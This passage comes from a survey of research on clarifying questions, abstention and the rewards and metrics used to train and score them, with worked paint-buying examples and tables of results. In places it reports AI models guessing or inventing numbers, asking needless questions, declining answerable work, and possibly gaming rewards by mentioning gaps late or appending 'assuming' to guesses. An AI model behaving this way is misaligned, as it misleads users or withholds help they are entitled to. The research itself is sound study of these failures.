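where x stands for any possible plan and L for its loss. In other words, it is the most that the safest plan could lose because the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true.

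Suppose a room has 45 square metres of wall, and the hidden fact is whether the new colour needs a third coat. Two coats take 9 litres of paint and three take 13.5. Buying 9 litres has a loss of 0 if two coats are enough and 1 if the wall needs three. Buying 13.5 litres has a loss of 0 if the wall needs three coats and 0.5 if it needs two, because the paint costs 50% more than necessary. Buying 13.5 litres is safer because its largest possible loss is 0.5, and this is the regret. If the shop sold only 15-litre tubs, one tub would be the best purchase either way, and the regret would be zero.

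Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't require probabilities, but this means a far-fetched possibility can count as much as a likely one.

The regret from not knowing a fact can be zero even when the fact is bad news. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged. Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. Not knowing Vehicle 1's deadline causes a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts.

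As controls, Tang and colleagues added "twins", facts that resemble the relevant ones but have a regret of zero. For example, one twin is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. This sounds as important as vehicle 1's deadline, but the best plan is the same with or without it. An agent that asks about everything would learn relevant facts and twins at about the same rate.

The table shows the results for four models from 2026, with a language model as the operator.

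| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when told every fact | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

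GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it knew every fact, but most of its first plans were unworkable when it had to ask for them. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked 11.2 questions on average and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

The comparison with twins is a little unfair to the agents, because an agent has to decide whether to ask before it has vehicle 2's deadline. A deadline of 9:00 might have changed the plan, so the question could have been worth asking even though the actual deadline, 10:40, didn't matter. The operator also refuses to answer broad questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher might answer. Each model attempted each task only once, so differences of 5 to 11 percentage points between relevant facts and twins could partly be due to chance.

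Agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked very few questions, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions. A rejected plan can therefore partly replace a question, as long as nobody has acted on the plan yet.

### Which requests deserve a question

A system also has to decide whether to ask at all. It should ask when its current answer is wrong and the user's reply would let it give the right one. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, argue that ambiguity alone isn't enough reason to ask. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it almost never does. A question is also wasted if the model still wouldn't know the answer after the user cleared up the ambiguity.

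Zhang and Choi test this by limiting the share of requests a system may ask about to, say, 30%. The system has to pick the requests where asking will help most. Picking at random would capture about 30% of the improvement from asking about every request.

Their own method, Intent-Sim, works as follows:

1. The model writes a clarifying question.
2. It generates ten replies that a user might give.
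3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. A program calculates the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of replies in each group. Higher entropy means more doubt about what the user wants.

In one example, a sentence to translate mentions a "trunk". Six of the ten simulated users mean the back of a car and four mean a storage chest, so the entropy is 0.67. In another, someone asks how many Grammy awards Whitney Houston has. Eight mean awards won and two mean nominations, so the entropy is 0.50. If the system could ask only one question, it would ask about the trunk because its entropy is higher.

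On factual questions with GPT-3, Intent-Sim achieved 49% of the possible improvement with a 30% budget. A simpler method, which measures how much the model's answers vary, did equally well. Intent-Sim was the best method in four of six combinations of task and model, but its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.63, little better than chance. Zhang and Choi used GPT-3 and small Llama 2 models, so current models might do much better.

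The method would need a change to work for quantities. Ten simulated users might give ten different wall areas, which would produce the highest possible entropy, 2.3, even if they all needed two tins of paint. Grouping the replies by the number of tins needed would fix this. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) instead compares answers from several models and chooses the question that most reduces their disagreement.

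Some newer models tend to ask questions in the cases they are more likely to get wrong. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to pick the item a description referred to. When GPT-5-mini couldn't ask questions, it was right 91% of the time overall, but only 71% in the cases it later chose to ask about. The Qwen models in the same test were overconfident.

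### How much the answers could help

Huang and colleagues classed between 16% and just over half of the questions in four well-known test sets as underspecified, and also measured how much it helps to supply the missing information. Their classifier, a small language model, agreed with expert labels on only 77% of 150 sample questions, so some of the questions it flagged were probably already clear.

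A second model then rewrote the underspecified questions to add the missing information. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o's score rose from 37% to 57% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to 50%. The score measures how closely an answer's words match those of the reference answer.

These gains are the most we could expect from clarification. The rewriting model had seen the reference answer, so it could always choose the right reading and may have made some questions easier in other ways. A chatbot has to work out what is missing itself and depends on the user's reply.

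For AI agents, the benefit of asking depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers to the agents' questions would raise task completion by 15.4 percentage points when the goal is underspecified. When a constraint is underspecified, answers would raise completion by only 1.2 points and compliance with constraints by 4.5. Clarifying a goal also made the work more expensive, probably because agents finished tasks they would otherwise have left incomplete.

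### Can the user answer?

Asking for the right fact doesn't help if the user doesn't know it. Someone buying paint can measure the walls or say whether the plaster is bare, but probably can't say how absorbent it is.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real software bug reports and had models ask about the gaps before a programming agent tried to fix the bug. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report. A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. The table shows the results for 250 reports.

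| Who asked | Questions per report | Answerable questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| Small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

In nearly two-thirds of its questions, GPT-5 asked for information that the user had already given or that even the full report didn't contain. The small model did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. It asked more often about error messages and other signs of what had gone wrong, the kind of information most closely linked to a successful fix. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, longer lists of questions contained a smaller share of answerable ones and didn't lead to more fixes.

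Answerable questions tended to be about something specific that the user could see or do. "Which Python version?" is answerable, but "What is the optimal version?" leaves the programmer's job to the user. People also seem to ask specific questions when they work together. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied a building game in which one player tells another, the builder, which blocks to place. Builders asked questions like "how should they be oriented", which were usually more about the aim of the task than about ambiguous wording.

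Using the full report as a stand-in for the user's knowledge is convenient but imprecise. A real user might know things the report doesn't mention, or run a test to find out. They might also ignore the question or answer only half of it.

Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator, with the hidden facts in front of them. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model playing the operator with ordinary instructions did this in only 7% of its replies. The human replies weaken the case for answering first and waiting for a correction, because a user may say "that's far too much paint" without giving the wall area. But this needn't be a serious problem if the system can ask again. After revisions, 7.6% of plans were unworkable with human operators, compared with 6.1% with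 the simulated one.

### How people react to being asked

Developers may worry that questions annoy users. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it replied, and replied to the other half straight away.

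Each participant received one reply that met all the stated requirements and two that broke one requirement each. Participants could accept a reply unchanged or ask for changes.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
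| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. But they checked the model's replies less carefully afterwards and accepted more of the faulty ones.

People mainly became more willing to accept any reply, whether correct or faulty. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and faulty replies was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so they didn't clearly become worse at telling the two apart. If one reply in ten is faulty, they would accept about 13 more correct replies and one more faulty one out of every 100. This is a good trade for questions about paint, but it may not be for questions about drug doses.

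People were especially likely to miss errors close to what the assistant had asked about. In one case, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves. It then recommended a lock that suited the user's answer but would take two weeks to arrive, when the user needed it within one. People accepted 60% of replies with this kind of error, compared with 43% of replies with an error in a part of the decision the assistant hadn't asked about. Similarly, a user who has just given the wall area might not notice that the system assumed one coat instead of two.

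The assistant tailored its replies to people's answers, so the experiment can't show whether people became less careful because of the questions or because the replies suited them better. The decisions were also hypothetical, and users spending their own money might check more carefully. In the experiment on unanswerable questions by Tsvilodub and colleagues, people took about 13% longer when a correct answer earned a larger bonus. Zheng and colleagues' questions offered two options, and choosing one is much easier than measuring a room.

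Users who want a quick result may prefer a guess. The developers of a company assistant report in *ECLAIR* (2025) that some people type only keywords, as they would into a search engine, and that inferring what they mean often works better than asking. They observed this in use and had not yet run a broad user study. Their interface answers first and then tells the user that the request was ambiguous.

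### How often agents ask

How often an agent asks for information depends on both the model and its harness, the program that runs the model as an agent. In *AM-Bench*, the rate of asking varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9 points).

Models that ask more often don't necessarily ask better questions. In *LHAW*, a model judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, the judge found too little clarification in 26% of trials with questions, and in 48% of the trials with questions where the agent failed. The most common fault was packing several questions into one.

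In Anthropic's data from real-world use, its programming agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Cosmic, a software company, cites Anthropic figures showing that on the most complex goals, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

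Most of these stops have little to do with facts missing from the request. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, which also repeats Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to offer a choice of approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21% and to clarify a vague request in 13%. If the 13% share also holds for the most complex goals, Claude Code asks about a vague request in roughly 2% of turns. Programmers often give their agent a whole project to read, so it can look up many facts that a chatbot would have to ask for.

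## How can a model be trained to choose among the replies?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of replies that earn a reward. When training rewards only answers, the model gets no reward for asking a question, and the remedy in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* adds a reward only for saying "I don't know". To teach a model to ask for the wall area or give a formula, a developer needs practice questions whose missing information is known and a way to score the different replies.

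### Making a gap on purpose

Tong and colleagues developed both for their method, Ask-Condition-Abstain Reinforcement Learning. They took complete problems from a public maths collection and had a language model make them incomplete in three steps:

1. **Build a reasoning graph.** The model splits the problem into background, conditions and question, then solves it. It records the solution as a graph, with arrows leading from the conditions through the intermediate results to the answer.
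2. **Break one condition.** The model picks a condition on the path to the answer, removes or changes it, and notes what is now missing.
3. **Rewrite and check.** The model turns the pieces back into a fluent problem. A filter, also a language model, then checks that the original reasoning was sound and that the new problem has no definite answer.

In one example, a contest has ten problems, with 5 points for a correct answer and a loss of 2 for an incorrect one. Olivia answered all ten and scored 29. If she got c right, then 5c − 2(10 − c) = 29, so c = 7. Both point values are needed to find the answer, so removing them makes the problem unsolvable. In the new version, correct answers add points and incorrect ones subtract them, but the amounts aren't given. It still contains the numbers 10 and 29 and reads like an ordinary exercise.

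Some of the changes are more debatable. One problem defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n, for any positive integer n, and asks for 11. The answer is 28, because [11] is 12 and [12] is 28. The broken version defines [n] only for n below 10, which leaves [11] undefined. Most readers would probably still extend the definition and answer 28, but the method treats that answer as a failure.

Human experts checked the filter on 556 problems and agreed with it on 93%. Of the problems it passed as unanswerable, 5.6% could still be answered. That is less than half the share of faulty changes that *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* found in a sample of its own data. The final training set had 120,000 incomplete problems.

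### A reward for each kind of reply

During training, a model judge sorts each reply to an incomplete problem into one of five types, and the type alone determines the reward. The scores in the last column come from a separate test, the Missing-Premise Benchmark.

| Reply | Reward in training | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 1.0 | 100 |
| Conditional formula | 0.6 | 75 |
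| Declining | 0.3 | 50 |
| Stated assumption | −0.3 | 25 |
| Silent assumption | −1.0 | 0 |

Tong and colleagues chose these numbers to express an order of preference and did not calculate them from the harm of errors and the inconvenience of questions. The numbers still determine how likely a gap must be before a model should ask. Suppose a right answer to a complete problem scores 1, while a wrong answer or a needless question scores 0. If the chance of a gap is u and the model would solve the complete problem with probability p, asking scores u on average and answering scores (1 − u) × p − u. Asking is better when u is above p / (2 + p), so a model that solves 90% of complete problems should ask whenever it estimates the chance of a gap at more than 31%.

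*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses rewards that require a model to be more certain that information is missing before it declines. The model earns 0.3 for declining an incomplete problem and another 0.7 if a second model confirms that it named the right missing information. It loses 1 for declining a solvable problem. A model that solves 90% of complete problems and can name what is missing should decline only if the chance that a problem is incomplete is above 66%. At 50%, it should answer, whereas under the first set of rewards it should ask.

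The extra 0.7 also addresses a weakness of rewarding by type. If someone asks how much paint they need, "What colour do you want?" is a clarifying question but doesn't help to calculate the amount. Tong and colleagues' judge has to avoid classifying it as a request for the missing premise, or the question would earn the full reward.

### What the training achieved

The Missing-Premise Benchmark has 274 incomplete problems, which three human experts verified. A model's score is the average over all its replies. GPT-5 scored 20.07, the highest of the models that Tong and colleagues tested without extra training. The others scored between 4 and 13.

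A program that declined every question without reading it would score 50, and one that always stated an assumption would score 25. GPT-5 could have scored about 20 by stating an assumption four times in five and making a silent one otherwise, or by asking a question one time in five and making silent assumptions the rest of the time. The first would be far more useful to someone buying paint, but the average would be about the same. The paper's breakdown by type of gap doesn't settle which GPT-5 did. Its six figures for GPT-5 range from 0.09 to 11.50, so they can't average 20.07, and they don't add up to it either.

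The next table compares ways of training Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The last two columns show the percentage of complete problems it solved from GSM8K and the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition.

| Training | Missing-Premise Benchmark | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 22.81 | 83.7% | 37.1% |
| Then answer-only rewards | 8.66 | 93.9% | 64.6% |
| Or rewards for right answers and "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.0% | 63.3% |
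| Or the five-level reward | 51.73 | 91.5% | 64.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement over answer-only training also came from the simpler "I don't know" reward. The five-level reward added a further 3 points for this model, 8 for the larger Qwen3-14B and 2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The score of 51.73 is barely higher than the 50 a model would get by always declining. The model must have given some formulas or asked some questions to exceed 50, but its other replies cancelled most of the gain. It began declining early in training, while formulas and questions became more common only gradually, so longer training might have taught it to use them more.

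On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 2.4 percentage points lower with the five-level reward than with answer-only training, and 5.8 points lower with the "I don't know" reward. This is surprising, because the "I don't know" reward should make a model require more certainty before withholding an answer (47% instead of 31%, by the calculation above). One possible explanation is that a model must locate a gap before asking about it, which may prevent some false alarms. But Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, losing 2.7 points with the five-level reward and 0.9 with "I don't know".

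Tong and colleagues also varied the share of incomplete problems in shorter training runs with 10,000 problems.

| Share of incomplete problems | Missing-Premise Benchmark | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

They chose 30% for their main experiments. Going from 30% to 50% would have raised the benchmark score by 9 points but lowered the score on each set of complete problems by 8 percentage points. The best share for a real chatbot depends on how often its users leave out a premise.

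The kind of gap also mattered. A model trained on the same amount of data, but with gaps like those in TreeCut's price puzzles, scored only 15.41 on the benchmark. Models may learn to detect only the kinds of faults they practise on, so maths problems alone may not teach a model to notice that a paint question lacks a wall area.

A simple instruction can also change the result greatly. When Tong and colleagues told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, even the answer-only Qwen3-8B declined 74% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP. Without the instruction, it scored 8.84 out of 100 on the same problems. The model trained with the five-level reward declined 91% with the instruction and scored 51.50 without it. Much of the training's effect was therefore to make the model object more often when no instruction told it to.

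### Is a stated assumption worse than declining?

The most debatable choice in the reward is to put stated assumptions below declining, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec usually favours an attempt.

The low rank makes sense for the problems in the training set. Nobody knows the typical scoring rule of a maths contest, so "7, assuming 5 points for a correct answer and −2 for an incorrect one" answers a different problem. Declining at least shows the reader that the problem is faulty. Rewarding stated assumptions is also risky, because a model could earn the reward by adding "assuming that..." to every guess and would have less reason to learn to ask.

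The Spec's preference is better for the paint question because living rooms have typical sizes and the user can correct the assumed area. If the system declines, the user has to guess, and few users will guess better than the system would.

No fixed ranking of replies can be right for questions about both paint and drug doses, since declining to name a dose is better than assuming the patient's weight. Putting asking first can also be wrong, for example when nobody is there to reply or when the formula is a single division. A ranking works within a narrow set of questions where mistakes have similar consequences, such as exam problems. A general chatbot that learned this ranking could withhold estimates that its users want.

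The ranking also has trouble with mixed replies. "About 9 litres for 45 square metres. How large are your walls?" contains both a stated assumption (−0.3) and a clarifying question (1.0), so a judge limited to one label has to choose between them. If it often chose −0.3, the model would learn to leave out the estimate.

### Letting the costs vary

Instead of ranking the replies, a developer can train a model to respond to their costs. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, gave a model the costs along with each question and used the reward

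accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The model could answer directly, list answers for several readings, or ask a clarifying question first. If asking would raise the expected accuracy by 10 points, it should ask when α is 2 but not when α is 20. If listing a second reading adds 15 words, this costs 1.5 points when β is 0.1 and 75 points when β is 5. High values of β suit a voice assistant in a car, where a long list is tiresome.

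Berant and colleagues had one copy of the small model Gemma 2 9B play the user, who knew the intended reading, and another play the assistant. They sampled many conversations for each question and pair of penalties. They then found which sequence of actions had the highest average reward across all the readings, and trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed it. Averaging across readings matters because a direct guess is sometimes right by luck, and the model shouldn't learn from that.

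The table shows the average rewards on PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial tables. The costs varied from question to question.

| Policy | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always ask first | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Choose after reasoning about the costs, without training | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Choose after training | 54.3 | 65.7 |

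The trained model beat both fixed policies on both kinds of question, though part of its advantage came from better wording of its answers and clarifying questions. On a set of ambiguous trivia questions, it asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and 18% when the penalty was 20 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only a prompt explaining the penalties, asked more often when penalized, going from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, but its rate fell only from 34% to 22%.

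The reward has no separate term for how serious a mistake is, but a developer can account for this by lowering the penalties for questions and words. Dividing those penalties by ten leads to the same choices as multiplying the penalty for errors by ten. A pharmacy's chatbot could therefore use a much lower α than a paint shop's. Someone still has to set the numbers, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from users' behaviour to future work.

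### Judging a question by what it leads to

In Tong and colleagues' training, the conversation ends when the model asks its question, so the reward can't depend on whether the question helped. Preference tuning has a similar problem. Human raters usually compare two possible next replies, and a complete answer can look better than a question even if it rests on a wrong assumption.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, simulated the rest of the conversation before comparing the replies. Suppose somebody asks about "football" without saying which sport they mean. The program creates several simulated users who mean different sports, has each of them answer the clarifying question, and lets the model reply again. It then counts how many users got the answer they wanted. The program prefers the clarifying question only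 if it satisfies more users than a direct answer does.

Training Llama 3 8B to ask questions in this way led to an F1 score of 36.5%, compared with 30.9% for training with an ordinary reward model that scores only the next reply. Both versions asked a question every time. A version that could choose whether to ask did so 57% of the time and scored 29.1%, while a model that always answered directly scored 24.8%. Zhang and colleagues had more success teaching models what to ask than when to ask. With Llama 2, the choice between asking and answering matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

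Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward these two skills separately. Their method, CIGAsk, measures how much a user's reply helps:

gain = ln P(right answer, given the user's reply) − ln P(right answer, without the reply)

A copy of the model that stays fixed during training supplies both probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 40% to 80%, the gain is ln 2, or 0.69. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the gain is zero. The program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, multiplies it by 0.3 and credits the result to the question.

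A further bonus teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear question directly. It also gains up to 1 for the accuracy of its final answer.

An example from PACIFIC shows why the wording of a clarifying question matters. A user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", got no new information from the reply and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

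The next table shows what each part of the reward contributed to Qwen2.5-7B's performance on PACIFIC. The answer score measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct answer.

| Version | Answer score (0 to 100) | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus for when to ask | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
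| Without the gain | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With the gain from the changing model, not the frozen copy | 60.7 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The bonus did the most to make the model ask, and the gain made its questions more useful. The last row supports using a frozen copy, because without one the measure of a good question shifts as the model learns. Each version ran only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

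The full version still asked many needless questions. Only about 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so out of 100 it would ask for clarification on 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same rewards, would ask about 13 useful clarifying questions and 3 needless ones. Li and colleagues didn't adjust the method for either model, so a developer can't assume that the same settings will work equally well on another.

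The gain also differs from the value of information, because it measures how likely the exact answer becomes, not whether the user's decision improves. A developer could fix this by treating the number of tins, rather than litres, as the right answer. The training data would also need the true wall area of each user's room, which ordinary chat records rarely contain.

### How far to trust a simulated user

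Methods that continue the conversation usually have a language model play the user. In CIGAsk's main experiments, this was GPT-4o, which knew what the user meant and was told to answer only what the model asked. The answer score fell only from 79.5 to 78.3 when a 7-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-4o, but it fell to 67.7 with a 3-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues checked eight of the smallest model's replies, and only one matched what the user meant. This simulated user once named research and development when asked which expense the user meant, instead of selling and administrative costs. When the simulated user gives a bad answer, a good question earns little or no reward.

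*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested whether training with less helpful simulated users prepares an AI agent for vague ones, by letting only part of the simulated user's replies reach the agent. These agents served such users no better than agents trained with fully informative ones, and asking more questions recovered little of the missing detail. In this test the details were lost after the user gave them, which differs from a user who never knew the wall area. Still, the result suggests that harder practice doesn't automatically make a model more robust.

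A scripted user avoids these errors but makes the task simpler. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026), a shop assistant has to work out which item a customer means, such as one of several jackets. The assistant scores 1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.1 for each question. With two possible jackets, guessing scores zero on average, while asking one decisive question and then answering scores 0.9.

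Without training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none and asked nothing in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Its average reward was 0.486, lower than the 0.584 for never asking. Training it to imitate an ideal questioner raised its average reward to 0.938. Two common reinforcement learning methods did not improve on that.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy then froze the model that had learned by imitation and used reinforcement learning to train only a small add-on. At each turn, the model wrote one possible question and one possible answer, and the add-on chose between them. The average reward was 0.940, almost the same as with imitation alone, but in the hardest cases the system stopped after the right number of questions 83% of the time, up from 67%.

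More than 99% of the add-on's choices followed the rule "ask while more than one item is possible", which a programmer could have written in one line of code. The rule works because the system receives a list of possible items and the customer always answers correctly, whereas a chatbot asked about a user's living room has no list of possible rooms.

### Stopping once the gap is found

Many reasoning models notice a gap early but keep working and eventually invent a number. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward, called SURE, that penalises the unnecessary work:

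reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer to a complete question or an abstention on an incomplete one, and 0 otherwise. The working has n sentences, and a model judge finds sentence k, the first to mention that information is missing. If there isn't one, the penalty is zero.

Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10. It earns 0.92 if it abstains after 12 sentences, 0.63 if it abstains after 40, and 0.13 if it invents a number after 40.

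A model can also avoid the formula's penalty by mentioning the gap later. Waiting until sentence 38 of 40 would earn 0.98. A model that invents a number and never mentions a gap earns 0.5, much more than one that mentions the gap and then guesses. The reward could therefore train a model to mention gaps late or not at all. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the first mention stayed in about the same place in three models and moved earlier in the fourth. That is reassuring, though longer training might still lead a model to delay or omit the mention.

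In four reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the training raised abstention on incomplete questions by about 15 percentage points on average, lowered accuracy on complete ones by 3 points, and made the working 44% shorter. A plain penalty for length shortened the working much more but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

SURE's main advantage is its efficiency. On school maths, a simpler reward for correctness alone did at least slightly better than SURE for three of the four models, both in solving complete problems and in abstaining on incomplete ones. More training with SURE didn't always help. After 20 steps, one Qwen model solved 95% of the complete problems and abstained on 77% of the incomplete ones, but after 200 steps it solved 76% and abstained on 73%.

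SURE also counts any kind of abstention as correct. It can teach a model to stop looking for an answer that doesn't exist, but not whether to ask for the wall area or give a formula instead.

Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, requires a model to list what the question provides, check whether anything is missing, and write "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it starts solving. If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop and abstain. The model first learns this format by imitating about 1,100 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for keeping to the format, acting on its own verdict and giving a correct reply. It loses a point for declining an answerable question.

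The table compares this with a plain reward for solving complete problems and abstaining on incomplete ones.

| Model and training | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Complete questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, plain reward | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking, plain reward | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
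| Qwen3 30B Thinking, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Both models now abstained on more than 99% of the questions in which they detected a gap, partly because the format leaves no room to continue after the verdict "unanswerable". The early check also helped the DeepSeek model detect many more gaps, but Qwen3 still missed more than a quarter of the gaps.

The DeepSeek model also abstained on 7.6% of the complete questions. If one question in twenty lacked a premise, the model would abstain on about 44 incomplete questions and 72 complete ones out of 1,000.

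Wrongly judging a question "unanswerable" would do less harm if the model did not then refuse. It could instead ask for the wall area or estimate the paint for a typical room, using the penalties that Berant and colleagues supply to choose between them. Gu and colleagues trained their models only to abstain after that verdict, so nobody yet knows whether the early verdict would also improve the choice among the other replies.

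## How should the replies be scored?

Developers usually keep whichever chatbot scores higher on a test, so a test that gives no credit for a good question or a correct formula may lead them to discard the chatbot that helps users more. Most common scores come from settings where a system can only answer or withhold an answer, so they can assess only some of the replies to the paint question.

### Counting abstentions

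Many tests of unanswerable questions report three related numbers. Recall is the share of the questions that call for abstention on which the model abstained. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were appropriate. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model can get perfect recall by never answering anything. Kirichenko and colleagues still chose recall as their main measure because the models they tested rarely abstained when they shouldn't have. That was reasonable for those models, but it wouldn't be if developers began to train for high recall.

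F1 rewards this trick less, but it depends on the share of test questions that are unanswerable. On Ouyang's puzzles with six facts, GPT-4o has an F1 of 70% with equal numbers of complete and incomplete puzzles, but the same behaviour would give 52% if one puzzle in twenty were incomplete. The same change would lower the F1 of a model that always abstains from 67% to less than 10%.

Precision, recall and F1 for abstention don't depend on whether the model's answers are right. A model that got every complete problem wrong could still have a perfect F1, so AbstentionBench measures accuracy separately. AbstentionBench also defines abstention broadly, so a model could raise its recall by adding a caveat to every reply, although its precision would then fall.

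### Risk and coverage

In selective prediction, coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw a risk-coverage curve, a researcher sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the risk at each level of coverage. Suppose a system answers ten questions, and its fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth most confident answers are wrong. The risk is zero at 30% coverage, 17% at 60% and 40% at 100%. A lower curve is better, and some researchers summarise the curve by the area under it.

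A single point on the curve is easy to manipulate, since a system that answers only the easiest question will probably make no errors. But low coverage isn't necessarily bad, so *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats lower coverage as a failure only when it also reports the risk.

The whole curve is harder to manipulate, but it only measures whether the system ranks its answers well. A system that gives three answers confidence levels of 99%, 98% and 97% gets the same curve as one that gives the same answers 60%, 40% and 20%. Neither system has to decide when to stop answering, so a chatbot could have an excellent curve and still give every user a number.

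### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most well-known tests score replies by accuracy, giving one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to make things up because, as in answer-only training, a guess can earn a point but "I don't know" never does.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a separate test for invented answers won't solve the problem, because developers choose data, methods and models by their scores on the main tests. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some invented facts could score 5 or 6.

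In the later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns of the table show the models' scores with penalties of 1 and 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score, penalty 1 | Average score, penalty 3 |
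|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 | −0.46 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 | −2.10 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. o4-mini's original lead therefore came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

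### A stated confidence target

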